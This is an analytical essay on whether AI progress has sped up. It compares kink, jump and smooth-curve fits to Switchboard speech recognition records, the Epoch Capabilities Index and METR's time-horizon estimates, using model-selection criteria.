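Suppose an analyst fits one trend line to the results before a gap and another to the results after it. If the two lines cross inside the gap, a single trend with a kink at the crossing point matches both exactly, giving the same RSS as two separate lines without a jump. Otherwise, matching both lines exactly requires a jump. The lines cross inside the gap if the one that is higher at the start of the gap is lower at the end.

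Ignoring for now the changes of test and the 1997 result, the trend lines on either side of the gap from 1995 to 2000 cross inside it. As with ImageNet, the trends are straight lines on the logarithm of the error, and results dated only by year count as mid-year. The error rate fell by 28 percent a year from 1993 to 1995, and by 7.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2002. In April 1995 the first line is at 43 percent and the second, extended backwards, is at 28 percent. By March 2000 the first line, extended forwards, has fallen to 8.5 percent, below the second at 19.3 percent. The lines therefore cross between those dates, at the end of 1996 and an error rate of about 25 percent. A line with a kink there passes through all four results.

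The gap from 2002 to 2013 is different because the lines on either side of it do not meet until the second half of 2017. The later line, through the six results from 2013 to 2017, falls by 20 percent a year. Extended back to April 2002, it gives an error rate of 165 percent, far above Cambridge's 16.4 percent. (Word error rates can exceed 100 percent because added words count as errors.) The later line is also higher in mid-2013, at 12.7 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for the earlier line extended forward.

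Matching both lines therefore requires an upward jump in the error rate, of 85 percent if it came at the end of the gap or tenfold if it came at the start. Every date in between fits equally well, so the data cannot determine the size of the jump. No such rise happened, and the fit needs one only because the error rate did not keep falling at its earlier pace during those years. Had it kept falling by 7.5 percent a year after 2002, it would have reached 5.2 percent by March 2017, slightly better than IBM's actual 5.5 percent.

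This conclusion depends heavily on the 2002 result. Cambridge's researchers had used the 2000 test while developing their system, so 16.4 percent may be slightly lower than the error rate on new recordings of the same kind. If that rate were 18.1 percent or more, the lines would cross inside the gap and a kink would be enough.

### The fits

The next table gives the fits to the eight results on the 2000 test, with break dates estimated from the data. It includes a cubic curve, the simplest smooth curve that can fall, level off and fall again.

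| Shape | Parameters | RSS | AIC | AICc | What the fit implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 0.301 | −20.2 | −14.2 | Error falls 6% a year throughout |
| Jump | 5 | 0.045 | −31.4 | −1.4 | 18% a year, with an eightfold rise in the gap |
| Kink | 5 | 0.009 | −44.6 | −14.6 | 3% a year until late 2013, then 21% |
| Jump-and-kink | 6 | 0.004 | −49.7 | 34.3 | 7.5% a year, then 20%, with a rise in the gap |
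| Cubic | 5 | 0.010 | −43.3 | −13.3 | A fall, a stall around 2006, then a faster fall |

A plain jump fits the data poorly. The best-fitting jump towards lower error falls between the 2014 and 2015 results and has an RSS of 0.074, more than eight times that of the kink. No single step after 2013 stands out either. The error rate fell by 17 percent from 2013 to 2014, 23 percent from 2014 to 2015, and 18 percent from 2015 to IBM's 2016 result.

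The jump-and-kink model's AIC is 5 points better than the kink model's, but the difference falls to about 1 point with Nakajima and Ninomiya's heavier penalty for the date of a jump. The kink model is only 1.4 points better than the cubic, so these eight results barely distinguish a sudden change of pace from a smooth curve with a stall in it. The kink model and the plain line score almost the same on AICc, though AICc is only a rough guide for models with estimated break dates.

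### The missing result from 2004

A score from the middle of the gap would help most in choosing between these shapes. IBM had a suitable system in 2004, but Chen and colleagues reported its error rates on the 2003 and 2004 tests (16.1 and 15.2 percent) rather than on the 2000 test. Saon and colleagues listed the 15.2 percent directly after Cambridge's 19.3 in their 2015 history, which makes progress in those years look slow, but the later tests were harder.

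Saon and colleagues ran their 2017 system on all of these tests, so we can estimate how much harder the later ones were. Its error rate was 5.5 percent on the 2000 test, 8.3 percent on both the 2002 and 2003 tests, and 8.0 percent on the 2004 test. Applying the same ratios to IBM's 2004 system gives an estimated error rate on the 2000 test of 10.7 percent from its 2003 test score and 10.5 percent from its 2004 test score. This assumes that the relative difficulty of the tests was the same for old and new systems. The one available check supports that assumption, since the ratio of the error rate on the 2000 test to that on the 2002 test was 0.69 for Cambridge's system in 2002 and 0.66 for IBM's in 2017.

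An error rate of about 10.6 percent in 2004 would mean that the record fell by 45 percent in just over four years and then hardly changed for a decade, until IBM's 10.4 percent in 2014. The 12.6 percent from 2013 would not have been a record. Replacing that 2013 result with the 2004 estimate in the fits reduces the kink's lead over the plain line from 24 AIC points to 1.5 and puts the cubic about 7 points ahead of the kink. The jump-and-kink still has the lowest AIC, but again only because its fitted error rate rises in the gap.

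The short ImageNet record left open whether the pace after 2013 was new. In speech recognition, deep learning cut the error rate by 20 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, but older methods had already matched that pace for one year, from 2003 to 2004. Chen and colleagues cut the error rate on the 2003 test by 21 percent, from 20.4 percent, the best score in the 2003 contest, to 16.1 percent a year later. Over the same year, Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, improved on their own previous system by 22.8 percent on a different test.

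### Was the stall real?

The flat stretch may partly reflect a lack of attempts to beat the record. From 2002 to 2004 a US military research programme, EARS, paid several groups to work on telephone speech, and NIST tested their systems. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page dates the first contest in that series to April 2002. Much of the progress came from resources that the programme supplied. Chen and colleagues found that raising the training data from 360 to 2,100 hours cut errors by 14 percent, about as much as their new methods did. According to Saon and colleagues, by 2017 researchers had not used the test sets from 2002 to 2004 in more than a decade. Stolcke and Droppo also describe telephone speech as an official task of "about a decade ago".

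There is also evidence that the older methods had no room left to improve. Saon and colleagues (2015) describe 2004 as the height of technological development for pre-neural systems, and add that by 2015 several groups could easily reach error rates of 12 to 14 percent with much simpler neural ones. That fits both explanations. The new method made good results easier to get, which drew more groups back to the test, and the first of them still did worse than the estimated 2004 score because their systems were simpler. Published scores are not enough to separate the two causes. That would require rebuilding a 2004-style system with the computers and effort of 2010 and scoring it on the same calls.

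Extended from 2017 to mid-2022, the plain line through the eight results in the table gives an error rate of 4.9 percent, the kink 1.6 percent and the cubic 0.3 percent. The best published result by then was 4.3 percent, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022). The line made the best forecast despite having by far the worst fit. One likely reason is that the test itself limits how low the error rate can go. Stolcke and Droppo cite a study of similar calls in which very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1 to 4.5 percent of the words. Programs are scored against one such transcript, so they have little room to improve below that level.

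## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its 2024 kink

Switchboard stopped being informative once programs came close to the limit set by its transcripts. According to Epoch AI, most newer benchmarks reach such a limit within one to three years. A record that short can hardly show whether a faster pace lasted. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts about 40 benchmarks on one scale to get a longer record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method, which Epoch AI developed with Google DeepMind.

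### One scale for many tests

The method gives each model a single number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope is large when a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most questions to passing most of them.

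The numbers can be estimated because the tests overlap. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, LLaMA-65B, from early 2023, solved 54 percent and GPT-4 solved 92 percent. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 solved 1 percent, o1-mini 47 percent and GPT-5 91 percent. On FrontierMath, which is harder, o1-mini solved 1 percent and GPT-5 27 percent. None of these tests separates all four models well, but together they make it possible to compare the weakest with the strongest.

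α(C − D) is the logarithm of the odds of success, the same scale on which the ImageNet record was nearly straight. On GSM8K, the log odds are 0.16 for LLaMA-65B and 2.44 for GPT-4, so the estimated gap in capability between them is 2.28 divided by GSM8K's slope, α. Other benchmarks give different estimates of the gap, so Ho and colleagues fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They used 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

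The scale's zero and unit size are a matter of choice, as with temperature. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points. The choice of scale does not affect whether a trend looks straight. The fit also does not use release dates, so it does not assume any particular trend over time.

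### Seventeen records in four years

The regular index leaves out models from before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark scores. For its study of the trend, Epoch AI included older models with as few as three scores, although every model near the frontier had at least four. It started the record in December 2021 because only two results from 2019 and 2020 would have qualified. Adding the older data hardly changed the ranking; the largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd place.

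This gave 149 models up to December 2025, of which 17 beat every earlier one.

| Release date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2021 | Gopher | 104.0 |
| 13 December 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 |
| 28 January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110.0 |
| 15 March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 |
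| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.3 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 |
| 9 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 146.8 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.8 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |

The results are unevenly spaced. Four fall in the first 97 days, and only one in the nearly two years between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. The early scores are also much less certain. Gopher's confidence interval runs from 82 to 110, while Gemini 3 Pro's runs from 152 to 158.

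### The search for a break

Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the record. At each date it fitted two straight lines that had to meet there, and it kept the date with the lowest RSS. (In an earlier version the right-hand line was adjusted afterwards to meet the left-hand one. Fitting both together moved the best date by one day.)

The best-fitting date for the kink was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast. The next table compares this kink with a single straight line. The AIC and BIC rows are Epoch AI's, and the AICc rows add the small-sample correction to its AIC figures.

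| Criterion | Line | Kink | Evidence ratio for the kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 | 13.5 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 | 5.7 |
| AICc | 49.7 | 46.9 | 3.9 |
| AICc, counting the noise variance | 52.6 | 51.1 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI counted two parameters for the line and four for the kink, including the break date. It left out the noise variance. This doesn't affect an AIC comparison, because the variance adds 2 points to both models, but it does affect AICc, whose correction grows faster than the number of parameters. With 17 results and the variance counted, the correction adds 1.8 points to the line and 5.5 to the kink. This reduces the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 2, which is too weak to decide between the two models.

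Epoch AI also tested the finding by drawing 2,000 new sets of 17 results from the original 17, allowing repeats. The kink beat the line on AIC in 90 percent of these sets and on BIC in about 80 percent. These percentages are not probabilities that the kink is real. A typical set contains only about 11 different results, but AIC and BIC count repeats as separate evidence, which tends to favour the more flexible model.

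Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty in the size and date of the change by resampling the underlying data and recalculating the frontier each time. The 90 percent intervals were 6 to 11 points a year before the break, 13 to 18 points a year after it, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. The interval for the date of the break ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Epoch AI calculated all of these intervals on the assumption that there was exactly one kink.

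Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. However, the first reasoning models in its data, o1-mini and o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, after that interval had ended. They could still be a cause, because two connected lines can fit a sudden rise only by starting the steeper line early. A jump in late 2024 could therefore pull the estimated kink back into the spring.

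### How much an estimated date should cost

Replacing the line with the kink lowers the n·ln(RSS/n) part of the score by 9.2 points. The kink has two extra parameters, the change of slope and the break date, for which the penalty is 4 points under AIC and 5.7 under BIC. The kink therefore scores better than the line under both criteria, and would do so under any penalty below 9.2 points for the two parameters.

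*The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* points out that without a penalty, the best fit would make every result its own segment, with an RSS of zero. Statisticians disagree about how large the penalty should be.

Epidemiologists have long used the kink model, which they call joinpoint regression, to follow trends in cancer rates. Nakajima and Ninomiya review this work. Kim and colleagues compared tests and criteria in 2009 and found that BIC was the most likely to pick the true model. The usual BIC-type criteria penalize a jump's date and a kink's date equally. In 2007, Zhang and Siegmund went back to the original derivation of BIC to derive a criterion for basic change-point models. Kim and Kim later drew on that criterion to propose separate penalties for jumps and kinks, though on intuitive grounds.

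Nakajima and Ninomiya gave this idea a theoretical basis with their penalties for AIC, which are 2 points for the date of a kink and 6 for the date of a jump. Distinguishing kinks from jumps can change an analyst's conclusions. When the two refitted British Covid-19 case counts and allowed the trend to be continuous at the breaks, their results suggested that some of the jumps in an earlier analysis might not exist.

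By their account, Epoch AI's penalty for the date was right. If that penalty were 6 points instead, the kink's lead would shrink from 5.2 points to 1.2, an evidence ratio of less than 2. *Change-in-velocity detection for multidimensional data* (2025), which looks for changes of speed in moving objects, uses an even stricter criterion that replaces BIC's ln(n) with ln(n) raised to a power greater than 1. With 17 results, a power of 1.5 would raise the total penalty for the two extra parameters to 9.5 points and put the line slightly ahead.

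A further problem with the 2-point penalty is that Nakajima and Ninomiya derive it by assuming that the slope changes somewhere. If the true trend is a straight line, there is no correct date to estimate, and the search picks the date where the noise looks most like a kink. *The development of an information criterion for Change-Point Analysis* (2015) analyses this kind of search over all positions and finds that the ordinary AIC penalty is much too small for it, though its result is for breaks in general rather than for kinks that must stay continuous.

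The choice of penalty matters most in marginal cases, as *Information criteria for detecting change-points in the Cox proportional hazards model* (2022) points out for survival data. An obvious change improves the fit so much that the penalty matters little. The index's kink is a marginal case, because its evidence ratio ranges from 13.5 to below 1 depending on the penalty.

### A jump in the same data

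Epoch AI compared the kink only with a straight line. It did not fit a jump, and it left smooth exponential growth for later work. (Its 2026 study compares eight curves on newer data. Whether 17 results can tell a kink from a quadratic is a separate problem.)

A jump is easy to fit to the published scores. The next table shows fits to all 17 scores and fits that leave out the three from before GPT-3.5, which have the widest confidence intervals. The AIC values follow Epoch AI's method of counting parameters and can be compared only within a column. The kink stays at 8 April 2024 throughout.

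| Shape | RSS, all 17 | AIC, all 17 | RSS, last 14 | AIC, last 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 236.8 | 48.8 | 216.2 | 42.3 |
| Kink | 138.2 | 43.6 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| Best upward jump | 146.5 | 44.6 | 73.1 | 31.1 |
| Best downward jump | 88.7 | 36.1 | 60.7 | 28.5 |

On all 17 results, an upward jump fits almost as well as the kink. The jump comes between o1-mini and o1 in late 2024 and raises the frontier by 7.3 points. The frontier rises by a steady 8.8 points a year before and after it, so the jump equals about ten months of progress. With Nakajima and Ninomiya's heavier penalty for a jump's date, the jump would score 5 points worse than the kink rather than 1. As usual, the forecasts differ widely, with the frontier at the start of 2028 at 187 if the change was a kink and about 170 if it was a jump.

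The model that best fits the full record is a downward jump, as in speech recognition. In this model, the frontier rises by 15.7 points a year but drops by 15.9 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A record cannot fall, so the drop represents a pause. The frontier rose by only 0.8 points in the 11 and a half months between those two models. Separate lines fitted before and after the pause rise by 14.6 and 16.0 points a year. On this reading, progress in 2024 and 2025 returned to an earlier pace, and the kink model's 8.3 points a year is an average of a fast period and a nearly flat one.

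That reading depends on the three oldest results. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, the pace was only 7.2 points a year. Without those three results, the kink is much sharper, with the pace rising from 4.5 to 16.0 points a year. The kink model then beats the line by 22 points on AIC, and by 17 on AICc with the noise variance counted as a parameter. It also beats the upward jump by 11 points and the downward jump by 8.

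Epoch AI says that its conclusions hold without the pre-2023 data, and it warns against taking the early scores at face value. In the fits above, those scores are the main reason the evidence for a kink looks weak. Their confidence intervals are 27 to 33 points wide, which is a good reason to give them less weight. But an analyst who drops them after seeing the result makes another choice that the criteria do not penalize. The 14-result table shows strong evidence that the pace was faster after early 2024 than in the two years before, but it cannot show that the faster pace was new.

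### Testing the method on simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested how well this analysis would detect a real acceleration. They simulated capability that rises along a straight line and then suddenly rises faster, for example from the start of 2027. In a typical run, 600 models appear over ten years, and each is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers removed scores near 0 or 100 percent, estimated the models' capabilities from the rest, and fitted a kink to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

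When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and an eightfold speed-up took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

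The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38 percent of simulated worlds with no acceleration, with the rate ranging from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. So an alarm is only weak evidence of an acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as likely in a world with an acceleration as in one without. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

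They then ran the same method on real scores from 2023 onwards. It put the break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 index points a year. The ratio is 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they required for a detection. When they included the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio was about 1.7 and the break came in mid-2024. These results agree closely with Epoch AI's later ones, but the two sets are not independent because they use largely the same models and benchmarks.

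All of the simulated accelerations were kinks, so the experiment measured how quickly the method detects a kink but did not test whether it would mistake a jump or a gradual curve for one. In a summary published alongside the paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations "might be more continuous" and would then need methods designed for them.

### Whether the scale creates the kink

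Changing the scale turned AlexNet from a jump into part of a steady trend, and the same doubt applies to the kink in the index. If each point below 129, the fitted level at the break, counted as 1.85 points, every model would keep its rank but the kink would disappear. The case for a real kink therefore depends on the claim that a point means the same amount of capability at 110 as at 150.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nothing in the data supports that claim. The size of a point comes from the logistic curve in the index's equation, much as the size of an IQ point comes from a decision to spread scores along a bell curve. Lewis considers the exact choice of curve a fairly minor issue. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so a different curve would not change the broad picture. The assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve,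 apart from their difficulty and slope, is more serious. Without it, the scores can only rank the models, not measure the distances between them.

Lewis also offers new benchmarks as an explanation for the 2024 kink. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and problems with many steps, which are the tasks reasoning models do best. These benchmarks may have shifted the index towards reasoning and exaggerated the gains of the newest models. In the index's own estimates, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. A similar shift could affect METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long tasks take people, so its acceleration in 2024 might not be independent confirmation.

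The reply is that the method allows for changing benchmarks by estimating a separate slope for each one, so steeper tests do not by themselves make progress look faster. Ho and colleagues also replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent and found that the line predicted held-out scores about equally well. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when they used all the benchmarks. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading developers report results than on those the developers ignore. That difference equals less than three months of progress at the average pace and could be due to chance.

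These checks show that the overall rise is robust, but they don't quite address Lewis's objection. A distortion that begins in 2024 could change the slope before and after the break while leaving the average about the same. Ho and colleagues did not report whether the kink still appears after each change.

Lewis's evidence is not conclusive either, as the essay admits. The newer benchmarks may really have steeper slopes, in which case the index handles them correctly. Older and easier tests may also look flatter than they are, because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the top on those tests. A more direct check would be to rebuild the index from only the older or only the newer benchmarks and see whether the kink remains. Lewis did not try this because using fewer benchmarks makes the scores noisier, which could hide a real kink.

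## METR's time horizons: exponential, faster than exponential or logistic

The points on Epoch AI's index have no meaning outside the index, whereas METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures progress by how long tasks take a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

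### From test results to a trend

METR's second task suite, in use from early 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this gives no valid time for 29 percent of the tasks. For those, METR uses an expert's estimate. The AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

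METR fits a curve to those results. A research note that METR published in March 2026 gives the formula, where p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50 percent. The model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of length h·(1/4)^(1/β). According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Those two horizons imply a β of about 0.8 and a success rate of about 26 percent on an eight-hour task.

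The curve averages over tasks of very different difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Release dates play no part in estimating a horizon. They come in at a second step, when METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date d and fits a straight line:

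ln h = a + b·d

Exponentiating both sides gives h = exp(a)·exp(b·d), so the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 0.693/b years. On this plot, a kink is a switch from one doubling time to another. A curve that keeps bending upwards, as a hyperbolic trend does, means growth is faster than exponential, while a logistic trend flattens.

### A faster pace since 2024

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), ryan_greenblatt put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR introduced its second suite, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before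 2024.

METR's latest estimates are in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

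| Period or date of estimate | Source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | METR | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | ryan_greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | ryan_greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Early 2026 | *METR Time Horizons* | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| November 2026 | Faisal | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Calculating from individual models gives nearly the same result. To grow from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to a 40-hour week by November 2026, the time horizon would have to double 4.1 times in about 15 months, or once every 3.7 months.

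The table is weaker evidence of a steadily rising pace than it looks, because the first row averages over slow and fast years, the next two rest on a handful of models each, and the last two agree. The post behind the early 2026 estimate predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computation. By November growth had not slowed, nor had it clearly sped up. This pattern fits a kink in 2024 followed by a straight line, but it also fits a gently steepening curve, because the two estimates for 2026 probably share many models.

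A separate analysis on the forum LessWrong compared a straight line with a kinked one on the logarithms of the frontier horizons. The kinked line, with a break in early 2024, had the better BIC. The analyst then refitted the break several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, although one in twenty fell before 2023. This spread understates the uncertainty, because any two of the reduced data sets share most of their models. For a well-behaved estimate, the true spread would be about twice as wide. The estimated break is close to the April 2024 kink in Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI's own fits to the horizon series also show an acceleration.

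### Four trends that fit equally well

In February 2026 another LessWrong member posted a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. METR estimates the horizons first and then treats them as exact when fitting the trend, whereas the reanalysis estimates everything together. It uses the same equation as Epoch AI's index, with an ability for each AI model, but gives a difficulty and slope to each task instead of each benchmark. It models a task's difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of the time humans need for it, plus a random amount specific to the task. These random amounts turned out to be large. A task one standard deviation harder than is typical for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

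The analyst tried four trends for how AI models' ability changes with release date, again adding a random amount because models released on the same day can differ in ability. The forecasts below are for a horizon of 125 years of human work at 80 percent success, a level that some forecasters link to fully automated programming.

| Trend in ability | Growth of the horizon | Average forecast date |
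|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | Around the end of 2032 |
| Quadratic or power law, weighted equally | Faster than exponential | April 2031 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never |

A power law can bend either way, but here it bent upwards. The saturating trend almost never reached even a horizon of one month.

To compare the fits, the analyst used a leave-one-out score, ELPD-LOO. It removes one result, predicts it from all the others, takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, and repeats this for every result:

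ELPD-LOO = sum of ln p(result | all other results)

The power law scored highest (higher is better) and the linear trend lowest, but the four scores differed by at most about 6 points. All four models had the same Brier score, 0.067, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome.

A gap of 6 points means that the best trend made the results about 400 times as probable as the worst did, but this ratio overstates the evidence because the score adds up thousands of small differences and has its own sampling error. Nine results, each half as probable under one trend as under another, could produce the gap, so a few unusual tasks could create or remove it.

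Leaving out one result at a time is also a weak test of a trend. If the removed result is GPT-5.2's attempt at one task, the model's results on other tasks already largely determine its estimated ability, so the trend hardly affects the prediction. The four trends' predictions would differ much more if the analyst removed every result from the newest models and predicted those. The near-tie therefore shows only that this score can't distinguish the trends, not that the record is uninformative about their shape.

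A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the earlier years badly. The researcher guessed that a line or a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. The analyst then merged METR's old and new data and fitted the four trends again. The scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points, but the older models added a visible kink that no single smooth trend fitted well.

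The analyst thought a kinked line with a break around the time of o1, in late 2024, looked better on METR's original graph than a straight line, but did not fit it as one of the four candidates because the program took too long to run. The newer data begin roughly where the kink falls, so the linear trend in the main analysis is in effect the second half of the kinked line.

Most of the other replies concerned the 80 percent horizon. A typical task of a given length is easier than the average success rate suggests, because a few very hard tasks lower the average. For one recent model, the reanalysis gave an 80 percent horizon of about 110 minutes for a typical task and about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He or she suspected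 that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. The dispute affects the level of the horizons more than their trend. Using typical tasks instead of random ones moved the forecast from April 2031 to June 2030, a smaller shift than switching between the linear and faster trends.

### The case for a ceiling

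Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. They present the fit as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as proof of a plateau.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The record time horizon was 92 minutes with o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes with Grok 4 in July, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

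The early inflection arises largely because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Their curve has a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, which is 4 percent of GPT-5's horizon but more than GPT-4's entire horizon, which Nguyen and Fithian put at 4 minutes. The early models therefore have little effect on the fit, which mostly describes the period since o1-preview in September 2024, when horizons rose by fairly even amounts. METR's exponential has a root-mean-square error of about 18 minutes, but METR chose it to minimise errors in the logarithm, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

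There is a more basic problem with estimating a ceiling early. In the logistic equation, h = L/(1 + exp(−g(d − m))), with ceiling L and inflection date m, the exponential term is much larger than 1 long before m. The horizon h is then almost equal to E = L·exp(g(d − m)), a pure exponential. At any date the logistic value is h = E/(1 + E/L). Rearranging gives the gap between the two curves on a log scale:

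ln E − ln h = −ln(1 − h/L)

At 10 percent of the ceiling, this is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The growth rate there is g(1 − h/L), which is 90 percent of its early value.

| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Gap on the log scale | Doubling time, if it began at 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 0.11 | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 0.29 | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 0.69 | 8 months |
| 80% | 1.61 | 20 months |

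According to METR's research note, the confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, or 0.69 on the log scale. A single measurement therefore can't show the gap between the exponential and logistic curves until the horizon is about halfway to the ceiling. Averaging over several models helps, but at 10 percent of the ceiling the gap is only 0.11, which a slight change in the growth rate can easily offset. If the record stands at 12 hours, logistic curves with ceilings of 120, 1,200 and 12,000 hours all imply nearly the same history. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would go from 10 percent of the ceiling to the inflection point in about 13 months, which leaves little warning of the slowdown.

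METR says it does not fit a logistic trend because it has seen no slowdown, and because with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences in the horizons produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a reason to distrust any estimated ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

### Testing the logistic forecast

The specific ceiling that Ge and colleagues' curve implies can be tested against later models. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for one of these, Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025. That was two months before Ge and colleagues' paper appeared, but the model was not among the paper's 15. The next table compares the measurements with two exponentials that start from GPT-5.

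| Model | Measured horizon | Logistic ceiling | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 3 to 3.7 hours | 3.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 to 3.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.5 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, by November 2026 | about 40 hours | 3 to 3.7 hours | 10.5 hours | 33 hours |

The logistic curve failed within weeks of publication. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end is above the curve's ceiling. The seven-month exponential also failed. It was off by a factor of almost three in February and almost four in November. The four-month exponential came closest. The measurements come from three versions of the task suite, so differences of 20 or 30 percent mean little, but the errors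 of the other two forecasts are much larger.

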